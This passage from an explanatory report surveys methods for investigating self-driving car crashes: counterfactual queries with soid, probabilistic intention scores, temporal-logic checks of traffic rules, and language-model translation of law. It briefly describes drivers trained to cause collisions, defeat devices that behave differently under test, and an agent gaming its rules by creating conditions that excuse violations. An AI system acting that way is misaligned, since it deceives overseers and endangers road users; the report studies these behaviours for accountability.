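5. soid adds the proven answer to the list. If the answer to a "might" question is yes, or the answer to a "would" question is no, it also supplies an example.
6. The investigator chooses the next question in light of the answer, or stops.

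Judson and colleagues call this the CLEAR loop, for "counterfactual-guided logic exploration and abstraction refinement". They adapted it from an established technique called CEGAR, in which a program generates its own counterexamples while trying to prove a stated property. In CLEAR, a person has to choose the questions, because nobody has a complete formula for proper driving to check the software against. The investigator must start by treating any behaviour as possible, and each answer rules some out.

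The examples in step 5 are useful in a dispute. If a company claims that its car always waits for crossing traffic, one example in which it doesn't wait refutes the claim. The company's own engineers can run that example to confirm the result.

In a later paper on the *soid* tool, Judson, Elacqua and colleagues add a browser interface for people who don't program. The investigator moves a slider to the critical moment, changes the other cars with drop-down menus, and asks whether the self-driving car might or would move or stop. Neither paper reports a trial with practising lawyers or crash investigators, so it's unclear how well they could use the tool.

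### Three cars that crash in the same way

For the test, Judson and colleagues trained three drivers with Q-learning. In this method, a program tries actions, collects rewards or penalties, and learns a value for each action in each situation. The three drivers shared the same surrounding code but had different rewards:

- The standard driver earned rewards for speed and heavy penalties for crashing.
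- The reckless driver earned 2,000 points for finishing its route and lost nothing for a collision. The papers also call it "impatient".
- The pathological driver earned 500 points for a collision and only 50 for finishing. It also earned a few points for waiting at an empty intersection while other cars were waiting to enter.

All three entered the intersection and caused the same crash. A written explanation might not distinguish them, because the same one could be true of both the standard and pathological drivers, that moving ahead was unlikely to cause a crash and brought them closer to their goal.

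The investigator therefore asks two questions. First, could a different turn signal have made the car stay still? Second, if the car had arrived before the other one, which wasn't signalling a turn, would it have waited to bait the other car into crossing in front of it? The answers should be yes and no for the standard driver, no and no for the reckless driver, and no and yes for the pathological driver.

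These are the measured answers:

| Question | Standard | Reckless | Pathological | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the car decide to move? | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 4.2 |
| Would it always move, whatever the signal? | No | Yes | Yes | About 7.7 |
| Would it always move, whatever the signal and across the range of positions? | No | Yes | No | 166–220 |
| Might it stay still, with the same signals and positions? | Yes | No | Yes | 138–280 |

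The answers distinguish the three drivers. A different signal could stop only the standard driver. The reckless driver moves in every case. The pathological driver moves regardless of the signal when the other car is in its original position, but stays still when that car is in some other positions, which is consistent with lying in wait.

The question about position differs slightly from the question about baiting. The answer to the baiting question for the standard driver was supposed to be no, but the last row shows yes, probably because the investigator let the signal vary as well as the position. The standard driver could be staying still because of a different signal, so reading the last row as a test for baiting would wrongly accuse it. A better test would fix the signal at "straight" and allow only positions outside the intersection.

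Most questions took less than 20 seconds. Adding a third car outside the intersection raised the time to about 17 seconds but created no new paths, because the car had no effect on the decision. The range of positions raised the number of paths from 3 to 19 and the time by a factor of 20 to 30.

Judson and colleagues report that "would" and "might" questions took nearly the same time. That holds for the signal questions, but across the range of positions the two forms took 220 and 138 seconds for the reckless driver, and 166 and 280 seconds for the pathological driver. A few minutes hardly matters in an investigation that lasts months. It matters more that a range in a single input had such a large effect, because a real planner has far more inputs.

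### Faults outside the learned part

soid analyses the whole program, including the ordinary code around a learned model. Judson and colleagues show why this is useful with a medical example. A decision tree classifies a person's diabetes risk partly from body mass index, and the code expects kilograms and metres but receives pounds and inches. The tree is correct, yet the program as a whole wrongly labels a high-risk person as low risk. A method that examined only the tree would find nothing wrong.

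The investigator asks whether any other weight would have led to a high-risk label, and soid returns yes in about four seconds. This shows that weight affected the result, but it is weak evidence of the unit error, because soid would probably return yes for a correct program too. A better question would be whether the label changes when the same person's height and weight are entered in metric units.

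A car could have the same kind of fault if one module reported speed in miles per hour and another read it as metres per second. The technical report on soid also works through a small piece of code implementing part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the rules for safe distances and proper responses. Today, soid is probably best suited to a real car's rule layers and braking overrides, since people wrote them as ordinary code with named inputs. An investigator could have asked whether Uber's software in Tempe would always have held back the brakes when the car needed to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared.

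### Reading a purpose from behaviour

The differences between the three drivers matter because the reason for a harmful act usually affects how severely the law treats it. Judson and colleagues quote the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked". A company that released the pathological driver would face much harsher treatment than one that released the standard driver, even though the crashes were identical.

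Some older software agents have a list of goals in their code, so an engineer can read their intentions directly, but a learned driver has no such list. Judson and colleagues therefore take a functional view of intention, judging it by whether the behaviour fits a purpose. They point out that a court can't replay a human driver's thoughts either. It decides that someone acted on purpose if the established facts are consistent with purposeful behaviour. The finding about the software then helps the court judge the person or company that controls it, so nobody has to settle whether a program can really intend anything.

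The same approach can help to divide responsibility between machines. In a second example, which they describe but did not test, a turning truck hides a pedestrian from a self-driving car. An automated intersection manager warns the car but mistakes the pedestrian for a cyclist. The car detects the pedestrian correctly a little later, but too late to avoid the crash. The investigator asks four questions:

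| Question | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Did the manager's warning lead the car to brake? | Yes | No |
| Would a correct warning about a pedestrian have led it to brake, or brake harder? | Yes | No |
| Did detecting the pedestrian lead it to brake, or brake harder? | Yes | Yes |
| If its own sensors had also mistaken the pedestrian for a cyclist, would it have braked less? | No | No |

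Pattern A suggests that the manager is largely responsible, because the car braked as if for a faster-moving cyclist and would have braked harder after a correct warning. In pattern B, the warning made no difference, so the fault lies with the car. If different companies built the car and the manager, the answer to the second question could determine which company pays.

### What the answers depend on

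A car can behave as if it were baiting another vehicle without having that purpose. For example, a car with one fault that makes it wait whenever another vehicle is a certain distance away, and a second that makes it ignore turn signals, would give the same answers as the pathological driver. The two questions worked in the test because the investigator had only three drivers to tell apart and knew how each had learned to drive. In a real case, the investigator doesn't have a short list of known drivers, so a pattern that fits baiting should lead them to look for other evidence.

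Besides the answers to these questions, the strongest evidence may be how the driver was trained. In the test, the pathological driver was given 500 points for a collision, which shows its purpose more directly than any question about its behaviour. An investigator who can get the code should ask for the training records too. The questions are still needed, because a network trained on recordings of human driving may have no reward to inspect, and a driver can learn something that its designers never meant to reward.

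The investigator's choice of questions also affects the result. One example, however unlikely, is enough for a yes to a "might" question, and the wider the family, the easier it is to find one. An injured person's lawyer could ask whether the car might ever fail to stop anywhere within 50 metres, while the company's lawyer could ask about a narrow range in which it always stops. Both answers could be correct. soid doesn't estimate how common a failure is, so a court would also need repeated simulations or driving data.

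Judson and colleagues considered limiting how far a family of hypothetical situations may depart from the real one, but decided that the distance would be very hard to define and left the choice to the investigator. A sensible safeguard would be to let both sides ask questions and to disclose every question and answer, including those that helped neither side.

Finally, the investigator needs the program. KLEE works on C and C++ code and can be extended to some other languages, and similar engines exist for Java, JavaScript and compiled programs. The investigator only has to understand the inputs and outputs, so a neutral expert could hold the code and use it to answer the investigator's questions without showing the code to the other side. The log must also be authentic. The code must be what ran in the car, and it must not contain a "defeat device", which makes software behave differently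 under test, as in the diesel emissions scandal.

soid also assumes determinism, so it can't yet handle software that draws candidate paths at random or whose decisions depend on message timing.

Judson and colleagues argue that their method makes a better witness than a human because the car, unlike a person, cannot lie. That is true only in the narrow sense that the solver's answer about the program is reliable. A company could still supply the wrong program, and a lawyer could still ask a misleading question.

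### Why deep networks are harder

The most serious limit is that soid has examined only three learned drivers, all of which used Q-learning in Duckietown, a toy simulator of small robot cars on miniature roads. The published tool doesn't support deep networks, the many-layered kind that real self-driving cars use. Both papers leave this to future work and suggest building on neural-network verifiers, which are programs that prove statements about a network's outputs.

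A common kind of network unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Each unit therefore acts like an if-then rule with two branches. A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of branches, which is too many to list.

Many verifiers calculate bounds instead. Suppose an input *x* lies between 0 and 2. One unit calculates *x* − 1 and another calculates 1 − *x*. Each outputs 0 if its result is negative, and the network adds the two outputs. Each output is at most 1, so the total is at most 2. In fact the total never exceeds 1, because the two outputs are never positive together. If the car brakes when the total reaches 1.5, the rough bound of 2 can't rule out braking. The verifier then splits the problem at *x* = 1 and calculates a bound for each half. In each half one unit always outputs 0, so the total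 is at most 1, which proves that the car never brakes. A large network may need an enormous number of such splits.

Reluplex, a verifier from 2017, proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each. Newer tools such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN can handle some image classifiers with millions of weights. They usually check whether a tiny change to the pixels could change the label, and can still run out of time. A driving model such as Alpamayo-R1 has billions of weights, generates text and computes a path over many steps.

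The network's input is an obstacle, as well as its size. In soid's test, the other car's signal was a single named input, so the investigator could change it by editing one line. An end-to-end network receives camera images. To ask what it would have done if the other car had signaled left, an investigator would need a formula describing every image that shows the same street with a left signal, in every plausible pattern of light and reflection, and nobody knows how to write one. A verifier can cover all small changes to the recorded pixels, but those changes don't turn a right signal into a left one.

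As of 2026, verifiers have therefore narrowed the gap mainly for small networks with named inputs. The scoring network in CW-Net, which computes a path's score from eight or ten concept values, looks small enough for current verifiers. An investigator could check whether any value of "close to cyclist" would have changed which path scored highest, with the other concept values held fixed. For a full end-to-end network, engineers can still test many individual cases by editing images and re-running the network, but they don't get a guarantee that covers every case in a family.

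### Scoring intention with probabilities

Some of the same researchers also developed a way to measure how strongly a car's behaviour favoured a collision. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, and Cano Córdoba expanded it in the thesis that also covers shields.

The method needs a Markov decision process, which is a model that lists the possible states of the road, the actions available to the car in each state, and the probability of every next state. From a given state, a program calculates three probabilities of a collision. *P*max is the probability if the car did everything it could to cause one, *P*min is the probability if it did everything it could to avoid one, and *P* is the probability with the car's actual driving policy. Two measures follow:

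agency = *P*max − *P*min

intention quotient = (*P* − *P*min) / (*P*max − *P*min)

Agency measures how much the car's choices could affect the outcome. The intention quotient ranges from 0, if the car avoids the collision as well as any car could, to 1, if it pursues the collision as well as any car could. If *P*max is 0.9, *P*min is 0.1 and *P* is 0.7, agency is 0.8 and the quotient is 0.75.

For a whole incident, the program averages the quotients, weighting each by the agency at that moment. Suppose the quotient is 1 when agency is 0.1, and 0.25 when agency is 0.8. The weighted average is (0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25) / 0.9, or about 0.33. A plain average would be about 0.63, because it would count the first moment, when the car could do little, as heavily as the second.

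Cano Córdoba tested the method on a simulated crash at a crosswalk, where a parked truck blocked the car's view and a puddle made the road slippery. The test allowed a conclusion only if agency was at least 0.5. A quotient of 0.75 or more then counted as evidence of intent, and 0.25 or less as evidence against it. In this crash the quotient was 0.73, but the test was inconclusive because agency was only 0.18, as braking or accelerating made little difference on the wet road.

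The program therefore generated similar incidents with a drier road, a clear view or a less cautious pedestrian, and added them until it had enough evidence or reached a limit of 100 incidents. It did this for three drivers:

| Driver | Incidents used | Intention quotient | Agency | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intent |
| Reckless | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Undecided |
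| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intent |

The reckless driver ignored the pedestrian completely, neither pursuing the collision nor avoiding it, so a score near the middle makes sense. Cano Córdoba suggests that negligence and recklessness will generally produce middling scores. That is plausible, but a court would still need another way to tell a careless design from an honest compromise between several goals.

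These results show that the measure can separate drivers built to be different. Cano Córdoba programmed the drivers and constructed the crash by hand, and did not test whether people would judge the drivers' intentions the same way. The cut-offs were also arbitrary. Cano Córdoba proposes that the parties agree on them in advance and make them stricter for criminal cases than for civil ones. They should also agree on how to generate the extra incidents, because whoever chooses them has a good deal of influence when a program keeps adding incidents until it reaches a verdict.

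The score also depends on which driving policies are compared. A car that never moves almost never hits anyone, so including it would push *P*min towards zero and make ordinary driving look more hostile. Cano Córdoba excludes policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. This is reasonable, but a company and an injured person could easily disagree about which policies make a fair comparison.

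Compared with soid, this method accounts for chance and for what happens after each decision, but it needs an accurate model of the road, the car and the pedestrian, while soid needs only the code and the log. The crosswalk model, with about 120,000 states and a top speed of 5 metres per second, was far simpler than a city street. The method also doesn't work directly on a neural network. Engineers would first have to translate the network's behaviour into a policy for the model, at least for the relevant situations, and any error would affect the score.

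Neither method reveals how the software interpreted its surroundings. Cano Córdoba gives the example of a car that misreads 30 km/h signs as 80. It speeds only in slow zones, so it appears to be speeding deliberately, although it is following the limit it read. Cano Córdoba argues that this car and one that speeds deliberately are equivalent for other road users, since both are equally and systematically dangerous. That is a good reason to take either car off the road, but it doesn't justify punishing both companies equally. If the recorder saved the speed limit that the software read from each sign, an investigator could tell whether the car misread the limit or read it correctly and exceeded it.

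## Checking recorded driving against traffic law

If a recorder saves a car's speed and the speed limit, anyone can tell whether the car was speeding. Most traffic rules are harder to check, because lawmakers wrote them for people who already know what a junction is and roughly how long to wait at one. Before a program can check such a rule against a recording, someone has to turn the rule into a true-or-false question.

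### From a written rule to a test

Engineers at the Technical University of Munich have worked on this since at least 2015. They follow a fixed order, starting by choosing the provisions that apply. For motorways, *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) draws on German traffic regulations, court decisions and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a widely ratified treaty. An investigator also has to use the version of the law that was in force at the place and on the day of the crash.

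Next, the engineers restate each rule precisely and break it into predicates, statements that are true or false at any given moment, such as "the car is stationary". Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues distinguished two tasks in this step in their 2017 paper *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*. Codification puts the rule's logical structure into symbols. Concretisation, which they consider harder, defines each predicate through quantities that a recorder can store, such as position and speed.

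The engineers then join the predicates into a formula of temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". A formula can require that something always holds, that it eventually happens, that it holds until something else does, or that it was true at least once in the past. Linear temporal logic can express the order of events but not how long they last. Metric temporal logic can also express duration, so it suits rules about waiting.

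Finally, a program evaluates the formula on the recording. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), the program turns each formula into an automaton, a set of states with instructions for moving between them. The automaton takes one step for each moment of the recording, and its state shows whether the driver has complied so far. The paper tests these automata on recordings of human drivers, partly to check whether the formulas are sensible.

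### Rule 171 on a short trace

Rule 171 of the UK Highway Code covers junctions that have both a stop sign and a solid white line, and it requires drivers to stop before they reach that line. It continues, "Wait for a safe gap in the traffic before you move off," but only the sentence about stopping contains a "MUST". Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) explain in *Mind the Gaps* that "MUST" in capitals marks a duty tied directly to a law, so a driver who ignores it commits an offence. Most of the Code's other rules describe what a good driver does.

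That sentence is easy to formalise. In 2022, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, wrote a formula for the German stop sign that can serve here:

always [(car passes the line ∧ stop sign ∧ no working traffic light) → once (for 3 seconds: line just ahead ∧ car stationary)]

The arrow means "if … then". The formula requires a car to have stood still in front of the line at a stop sign for three seconds whenever it passes that line. "Just ahead" means less than 1 metre away, and "stationary" means a speed of at most 0.1 metres per second, to allow for measurement error.

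In this invented trace, a car approaches a stop line while a van on the main road drives towards the junction at a steady 12 metres per second:

| Time (s) | Car's speed (m/s) | Car's distance from the line (m) | Stationary, line just ahead? | Van's distance from the junction (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | No | 120 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | No | 108 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | No | 96 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.4 | Yes | 84 |
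| 4 | 0 | 0.4 | Yes | 72 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.4 | Yes | 60 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.1 past it | No | 48 |

The car passes the line between 5 and 6 seconds, so the program checks for a three-second stop before that. It finds a stop of only two seconds, from 3 to 5, and reports a violation. But rule 171 sets no minimum time. If the engineer had set the threshold at one second, the program would have found that the same car complied, and a British court might well agree that it stopped.

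The recording also has to go back far enough. If the car crashed in the junction at 11 seconds and the recording began seven seconds earlier, it would show only one second of the stop. The program would then report a violation even with a two-second threshold.

Small choices in the logic can also change what a rule requires. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (Schwammberger and Alves, 2021) reproduces an earlier formula for rule 171, in which the car stops until there is a safe gap and the gap then lasts until the car enters. In this logic, "until" is satisfied immediately if the second condition is already true. On an empty road the gap exists from the start, so the formula does not require the car to stop. Someone reading the formula as everyday English could easily miss the error, because "stop until there is a gap" suggests that the car does stop.

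### What counts as a safe gap

The second half of rule 171 is much harder to test. The car in the trace moves off at 5 seconds and accelerates at 1 metre per second squared. Suppose it has to travel 9.7 metres before its rear bumper is clear of the van's lane. That takes √(2 × 9.7), or about 4.4 seconds, so the car is clear at about 9.4 seconds. The van arrives at 10 seconds without having braked. Testing the rule then means deciding whether a gap that left about 0.6 seconds to spare was safe.

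Schwammberger and Alves define a safe gap as a free stretch of road at least as long as the car. The junction was empty when the car moved off, so the gap was safe by that definition. The definition does not include the speed of approaching traffic, although their car separately checks whether its planned path crosses another vehicle's.

Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff use time instead. In their formulas, a car endangers another if it makes the other brake, or if it leaves the shared part of the junction less than a second before the other arrives. The gap was unsafe by that test, but would have been safe with a margin of half a second.

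No measurement can settle which margin is right, because "safe gap" has open texture, meaning that how it applies depends on the circumstances. A careful driver would want a longer gap on a wet road or in front of a motorcyclist, and might accept a shorter one if the van were slowing to turn. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) points out that lawmakers choose such terms deliberately to keep the law flexible. The law loses that flexibility when an engineer replaces the term with a number so that the program can run.

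Recordings of real drivers help less than one might hope in choosing the formulas' thresholds. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff checked their formulas against drone recordings of two German junctions, and about 90% of vehicles complied with the stop-sign formula. But most of the vehicles never passed a stop sign, and the formula automatically counts those as compliant, so the roughly 10% that broke the rule were more than a fifth of those that did pass one. These drivers typically rolled through slowly, or stopped on the line or just beyond it. If an engineer set the thresholds to match ordinary behaviour, the formula would count rolling stops as compliant.

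### What a machine-checked proof adds

A program that applies an agreed definition may still contain a mistake. Rizaldi and his co-authors guard against this with Isabelle, a theorem prover that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones. They use it for the distance a car should keep from the one in front. Rizaldi and Immler (2020) note in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* that the Vienna Convention defines this distance only informally.

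Comparing where two cars would stop can miss a collision that happens while both are still moving. Suppose the front car is travelling at 25 metres per second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The rear car is travelling at 30 metres per second, reacts after one second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The front car stops after about 78.1 metres and the rear car after 86.25, so by this comparison a gap of 8.2 metres is enough. But even with a gap of 12 metres, the cars collide about 1.6 seconds after the front car starts braking.

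The 2017 checker handles this case with a second formula, which gives a minimum of about 17.1 metres. Rizaldi and colleagues proved in Isabelle that the checker approves a gap exactly when the two cars would not collide, given their speeds, reaction time and braking. Isabelle then generated the program from the definitions, so nobody had to retype the formulas. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the generated program used floating-point numbers in the published example, so rounding could affect the result very close to the limit, as in replay.

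A proof can't show that a formula captures what the law means. The same paper formalised Germany's overtaking rules, one of which requires a driver to return to the right-hand lane "as soon as possible". Rizaldi and colleagues first read this as returning at the exact moment when the distance becomes safe, and a simulated car that returned a little later broke the rule. They then weakened the formula to require only that the distance be safe when the car returns, and the same manoeuvre complied. Most human drivers would probably break the strict version, but the weak one lets a car stay in the fast lane indefinitely.

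Two years earlier, Rizaldi and Althoff went much further in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, arguing that nobody could hold a car responsible for a collision if engineers could prove that it always obeys the traffic rules. Their own formulas undermine this argument, because they formalise the first rule, to avoid damaging the road or other road users, as never touching a road boundary or another road user. A car that is hit from behind at a red light breaks that rule. A car that obeys every rule on the list has, by definition, never been in a collision, so engineers could never use the proof to excuse it from responsibility for one.

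To fix the rule, engineers would have to define which collisions are the car's fault, which is what they hoped to determine with the rules.

### Exceptions and conflicting rules

Traffic law has many exceptions. Zin and colleagues worked with 20 rules that German courts have derived from a single road marking, the solid white line. One rule forbids a vehicle or its load from projecting over the line, but another allows a properly stowed load to do so if traffic on the right would otherwise be in danger and the load does not endanger oncoming traffic.

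In ordinary logic these two rules contradict each other, because a lorry leaving room for a cyclist would be both forbidden and allowed to let its load stick out. An engineer can fix this by writing the exception into the first rule, as the German stop-sign formula does with its clause about traffic lights. But once a formula includes exceptions from a few dozen court decisions, it becomes hard to read and hard to change without introducing errors.

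Defeasible logic keeps the rules separate and ranks them. A conclusion stands unless a stronger rule defeats it:

- Rule 1: if the load projects over the line, the driver has broken the law.
- Rule 2: if the load is properly stowed, traffic on the right would otherwise be in danger and oncoming traffic is safe, the load may project.
- Rule 2 outranks rule 1.

If the program is given only the fact that the load projected, it reports a violation. If someone adds that there was a cyclist on the right and no oncoming traffic, it withdraws that report. Lawyers argue in a similar way, with one side establishing a breach and the other bringing facts that excuse it. Because a missing fact can change the verdict, the investigator needs to know whether the recorder could have detected the cyclist.

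Sartor and colleagues cite a framework that checks automated vehicles against the traffic rules of Queensland, Australia. It uses a version of defeasible logic with explicit obligations, prohibitions and permissions, and it identifies vague expressions that need interpretation before a program can apply them. Its developers tested it in 40 experiments covering eight traffic scenarios. Deciding which rule overrides another is a legal judgement, and if an engineer ranks two rules in the wrong order, the program will excuse the wrong drivers whenever the two conflict.

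### Possible violations and punishable ones

Sartor and colleagues separate detecting a breach from judging it. They wrote the Highway Code's junction rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a program can convert to Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, so a lawyer can read the same rules that the computer applies. In a simulation with three roads and two junctions, cars and ambulances query these rules before they act.

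Other programs, called monitors, each watch one stretch of road, much like a traffic camera. A monitor can detect a vehicle's position and speed and the colour of the traffic light. If the light is red and the vehicle isn't stationary, the monitor records a potential violation without doing any legal reasoning.

A validator then works out whether the vehicle had permission to do what it did. If a vehicle enters the junction on red, the validator labels the violation punishable for an ordinary car but mitigated for an ambulance, which receives no penalty. The program can also translate each step of its reasoning back into English, so the driver or the company can dispute a particular step.

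This division of labour seems better for accountability than having the monitor ignore ambulances, because the log keeps every potential violation, including the excused ones, along with the validator's reasons for excusing them. If a company's cars cross red lights 200 times a month with an excuse each time, a regulator can examine the excuses.

Like a monitor that shares a network's mistakes, the validator can miss the vehicle's errors because it decides what was permissible using the same rules the vehicle used. If those rules wrongly allowed taxis to pass red lights, a taxi would drive through one, the monitor would record it, and the validator would classify it as permissible. An investigator should use a rule base written independently of the vehicle's.

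The simulation also assumes that the sensors are always right, and a validator can recognise only the excuses someone has written down. Prolog has trouble with rules that involve time. Zin and colleagues found that when their language model translated a rule like "Stop until the light turns green" into Prolog, it tended to produce a permanent ban on moving. Temporal logic handles such rules easily, so a complete checker would probably combine it with a system for exceptions.

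### Language models that read the law

Writing these formulas by hand is slow, and the work has to be repeated whenever the law changes. Zin and colleagues used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model now well behind the best models, to translate the 20 white-line rules into Prolog. They prompted it to identify who must do what, describe the road scene implied by the rule, write the code and explain it. The model translated 15 rules correctly, compared with 12 when the prompt contained worked examples instead.

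A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes, but it still couldn't find a number that the law doesn't contain. When the law used a vague term, GPT-4.1 often wrote a predicate such as "safe distance" and left it undefined. This is less misleading than an invented figure, but it gives the program nothing to measure.

A larger system from April 2026 finds the relevant law as well as translating it. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, started with five Chinese legal documents, which they divided into 310 provisions. They also built a catalogue of 227 tags that describe traffic scenes, such as "T-intersection". The system works in three steps:

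1. A language model, with a short trained prompt for each tag, decides which tags each provision depends on.
2. For a given scene, the system selects every provision whose tags are all present.
3. The model converts those provisions into a list of things the car must do and a list of things it must not do.

In the first step, the model found 95.3% of the correct tags, and 76.3% of the tags it chose were correct. Its average F1 score was 0.804, compared with 0.513 for the best alternative method. A missed tag makes a provision apply too widely, while a wrongly added tag can exclude the provision from scenes where it should apply. The second error is more serious for an investigator, who won't see a rule that the system failed to select.

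Jian and colleagues tested the final lists on 896 combinations of tags from a public set of Chinese traffic scenes. The lists scored 0.733 for required behaviour and 0.772 for forbidden behaviour, about twice as high as the best alternatives. These scores measure word overlap with lists written by people, which is a poor test of legal accuracy. "Yield to vehicles from the left" and "yield to vehicles from the right" share five of their six words and would score 0.83, but a car following the wrong one could cause a crash. A stricter score, based on pairs of neighbouring words, was lower at 0.592 and 0.675.

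The researchers also adapted the system to monitor compliance from inside the car, and tested 20 self-driving systems with it in a Chinese national competition. The cars drove on real roads while software added virtual traffic around them. The monitor compared the movements of all road users with the legal requirements for each scene. It flagged 85% of the systems for crossing lane markings illegally, for example by changing lanes over a solid white line. It flagged more than half for failing to give way properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians at crosswalks.

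Jian and colleagues report that experts confirmed all the monitor's results, but they don't say how the experts looked for violations that the monitor had missed. The virtual traffic also made monitoring easier, because the software knew exactly where each virtual vehicle was. On an ordinary drive, the monitor would depend on the car's sensors and would miss anything they failed to detect.

### Arguing over whether a rule applies

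People sometimes disagree about whether a rule should apply at all. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, March 2026), a thesis, describes a learned agent supervised by several advisors, each representing a stakeholder. In an earlier design that the thesis builds on, the stakeholders included the user, the manufacturer and law enforcement. The advisors give arguments for and against applying a rule in the current situation. A separate part of the program, the judge, weighs these arguments and decides whether the agent has broken the rule. The agent then learns from the decision.

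This relies on formal argumentation, which represents arguments as points and attacks between them as arrows. Suppose that speeding is forbidden. One advisor argues that the ban shouldn't apply because a passenger needs a hospital. Another replies that the road is icy, so speeding would put the passenger in more danger. If nobody answers the second argument, it defeats the first, and the ban still applies. A reviewer can see in the record which argument determined the outcome, and can reject that argument without examining the agent's network.

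Alcaraz tested the supervisor in simulated taxi tasks, which are far simpler than city traffic. The thesis's idea of norm avoidance may be more useful to investigators. It describes an agent learning to game its rules, for instance by creating the conditions that cancel them. A car might be allowed to cross a solid line whenever something blocks its lane. If it learned to pull up close behind parked lorries, it would repeatedly gain permission to cross. A validator that checked only the crossing would excuse it each time, so an investigator should also check how the exception came to apply.

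### The case for formal checks and its limits

The main argument for formal checks is that the same trace and formula always give the same verdict, no matter who runs the program or who made the car. Human reviewers are less predictable. The two Volvo engineers, for example, judged the same explanations very differently. Engineers also need to know before a crash what the law will require of the car, and they can learn this from the formula. A lawyer can also inspect the formula and challenge a particular number in it, which is harder to do with an expert's general impression.

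Critics reply that the program is consistent only in applying the test an engineer chose. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff consulted lawyers and cite statutes and court decisions for their rules, but they list the eight numbers used in their tests, including the three-second stop and the one-second margin, only as "user-defined". The verdict on the invented trace depended on those numbers. A court might accept a printout that relies on an engineer's definition of "safe gap", even though it would never let a company's engineer rule on what the term means.

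Breaking a traffic rule can also be the right thing to do, such as when a driver crosses a solid line to avoid hitting a child. Few people would want a car that did otherwise. Jian and colleagues say future systems should allow temporary departures from the rules in dangerous situations. Defeasible logic can represent such exceptions, but only if someone foresaw them.

A program can also miss a violation, which is more serious because it may clear a dangerous car. In the Tempe crash, a program that checked only who had priority would have found nothing wrong with the car, since the woman had to yield. The relevant duty was to exercise due care, and nobody has written a convincing formula for that.

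The critics seem to be right about using formal checks to reach verdicts, but their objections are weaker against using them to establish facts. The program could report the thresholds at which its answer changes instead of printing "violation" or "no violation". For the invented trace, it would report that the car stood still for 2.0 seconds, 0.4 metres behind the line, and left the van's lane 0.6 seconds before the van arrived. The car therefore complied if the law requires a stop of no more than 2.0 seconds and a margin of no more than 0.6 seconds. Both sides could accept those figures and then argue about how large a margin the law requires, which a judge would have to decide.

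### The careful and competent driver

Courts have long applied vague duties by considering what an imagined reasonable person would do. Sartor and colleagues quote the 1856 English case *Blyth v Birmingham Waterworks*, which defined negligence by what a "prudent and reasonable man" would or wouldn't do. They argue that a self-driving car should perform at least as well as a human who takes due care in the same conditions.

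The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts a version of this idea into British law. It requires the government's safety principles to aim for self-driving cars that are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is higher than average driving, since average drivers get tired, look at their phones and roll through stop signs. It also covers conduct that no specific rule mentions, such as slowing down near a school when children are on the pavement.

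To apply the standard to a trace, engineers build a reference driver, a model of what such a person would have done in the same situation. UN Regulation No. 157, the older rule on automated lane keeping, includes a simple reference driver for cases such as another vehicle cutting in. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and a further 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of 0.774 g. If the reference driver would have avoided the collision, the automated car should have done so too.

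At 20 metres per second, roughly the speed of the car in Tempe, the model driver travels 23 metres before braking begins and about 32 more before stopping, for a total of about 55 metres. In the police re-enactment, an officer could see a colleague from 194 metres away. The officer knew what to look for, but the model driver would still have had plenty of room to stop. This comparison is more useful than checking who had priority because it bears directly on due care.

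The model also depends on thresholds. If the driver took two seconds to react instead of 1.15, the stopping distance would grow by 17 metres. But regulators chose these numbers in public and before any particular crash, which is an advantage over numbers that a company's expert picks afterwards. Waymo has published a model of a driver who is never impaired and always watches the developing conflict. That is a demanding comparison, although Waymo has an interest in how its own cars score against it.

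People also disagree about what the reference driver should be able to see. A lidar can detect a pedestrian in the dark long before a human could. If the reference driver has human eyesight, a car can ignore what its own sensors detected and still meet the standard. That seems too lenient after a crash in which the trace shows that the car had detected the person. Giving the reference driver the car's sensors means that a company that installs better ones faces a stricter test than its rivals, so a court that does this should be careful not to reward companies for installing worse sensors.

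Most reference drivers also start from the moment a hazard appears. They can show whether someone would have braked in time for a child who ran out from behind an ice-cream van, but not whether a careful driver would already have slowed down on seeing the van. A court still needs evidence from people about how they drive past such vans to decide that.

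## How the evidence reaches investigators and courts

A court can compare a car with a careful human driver, or rely on an exact replay, only if someone obtains the trace. After most crashes, the company that makes the software has the fullest copy and the best tools for reading it, but may also have the most to lose from what it contains.

### Who can ask for the data

In the United States, access depends on the kind of record and where it is kept. The federal Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data in a car's EDR the property of its owner or lessee. Anyone else needs consent or a court order to access it, with a few exceptions, such as federal safety investigations. The act doesn't cover camera footage on a company's servers.

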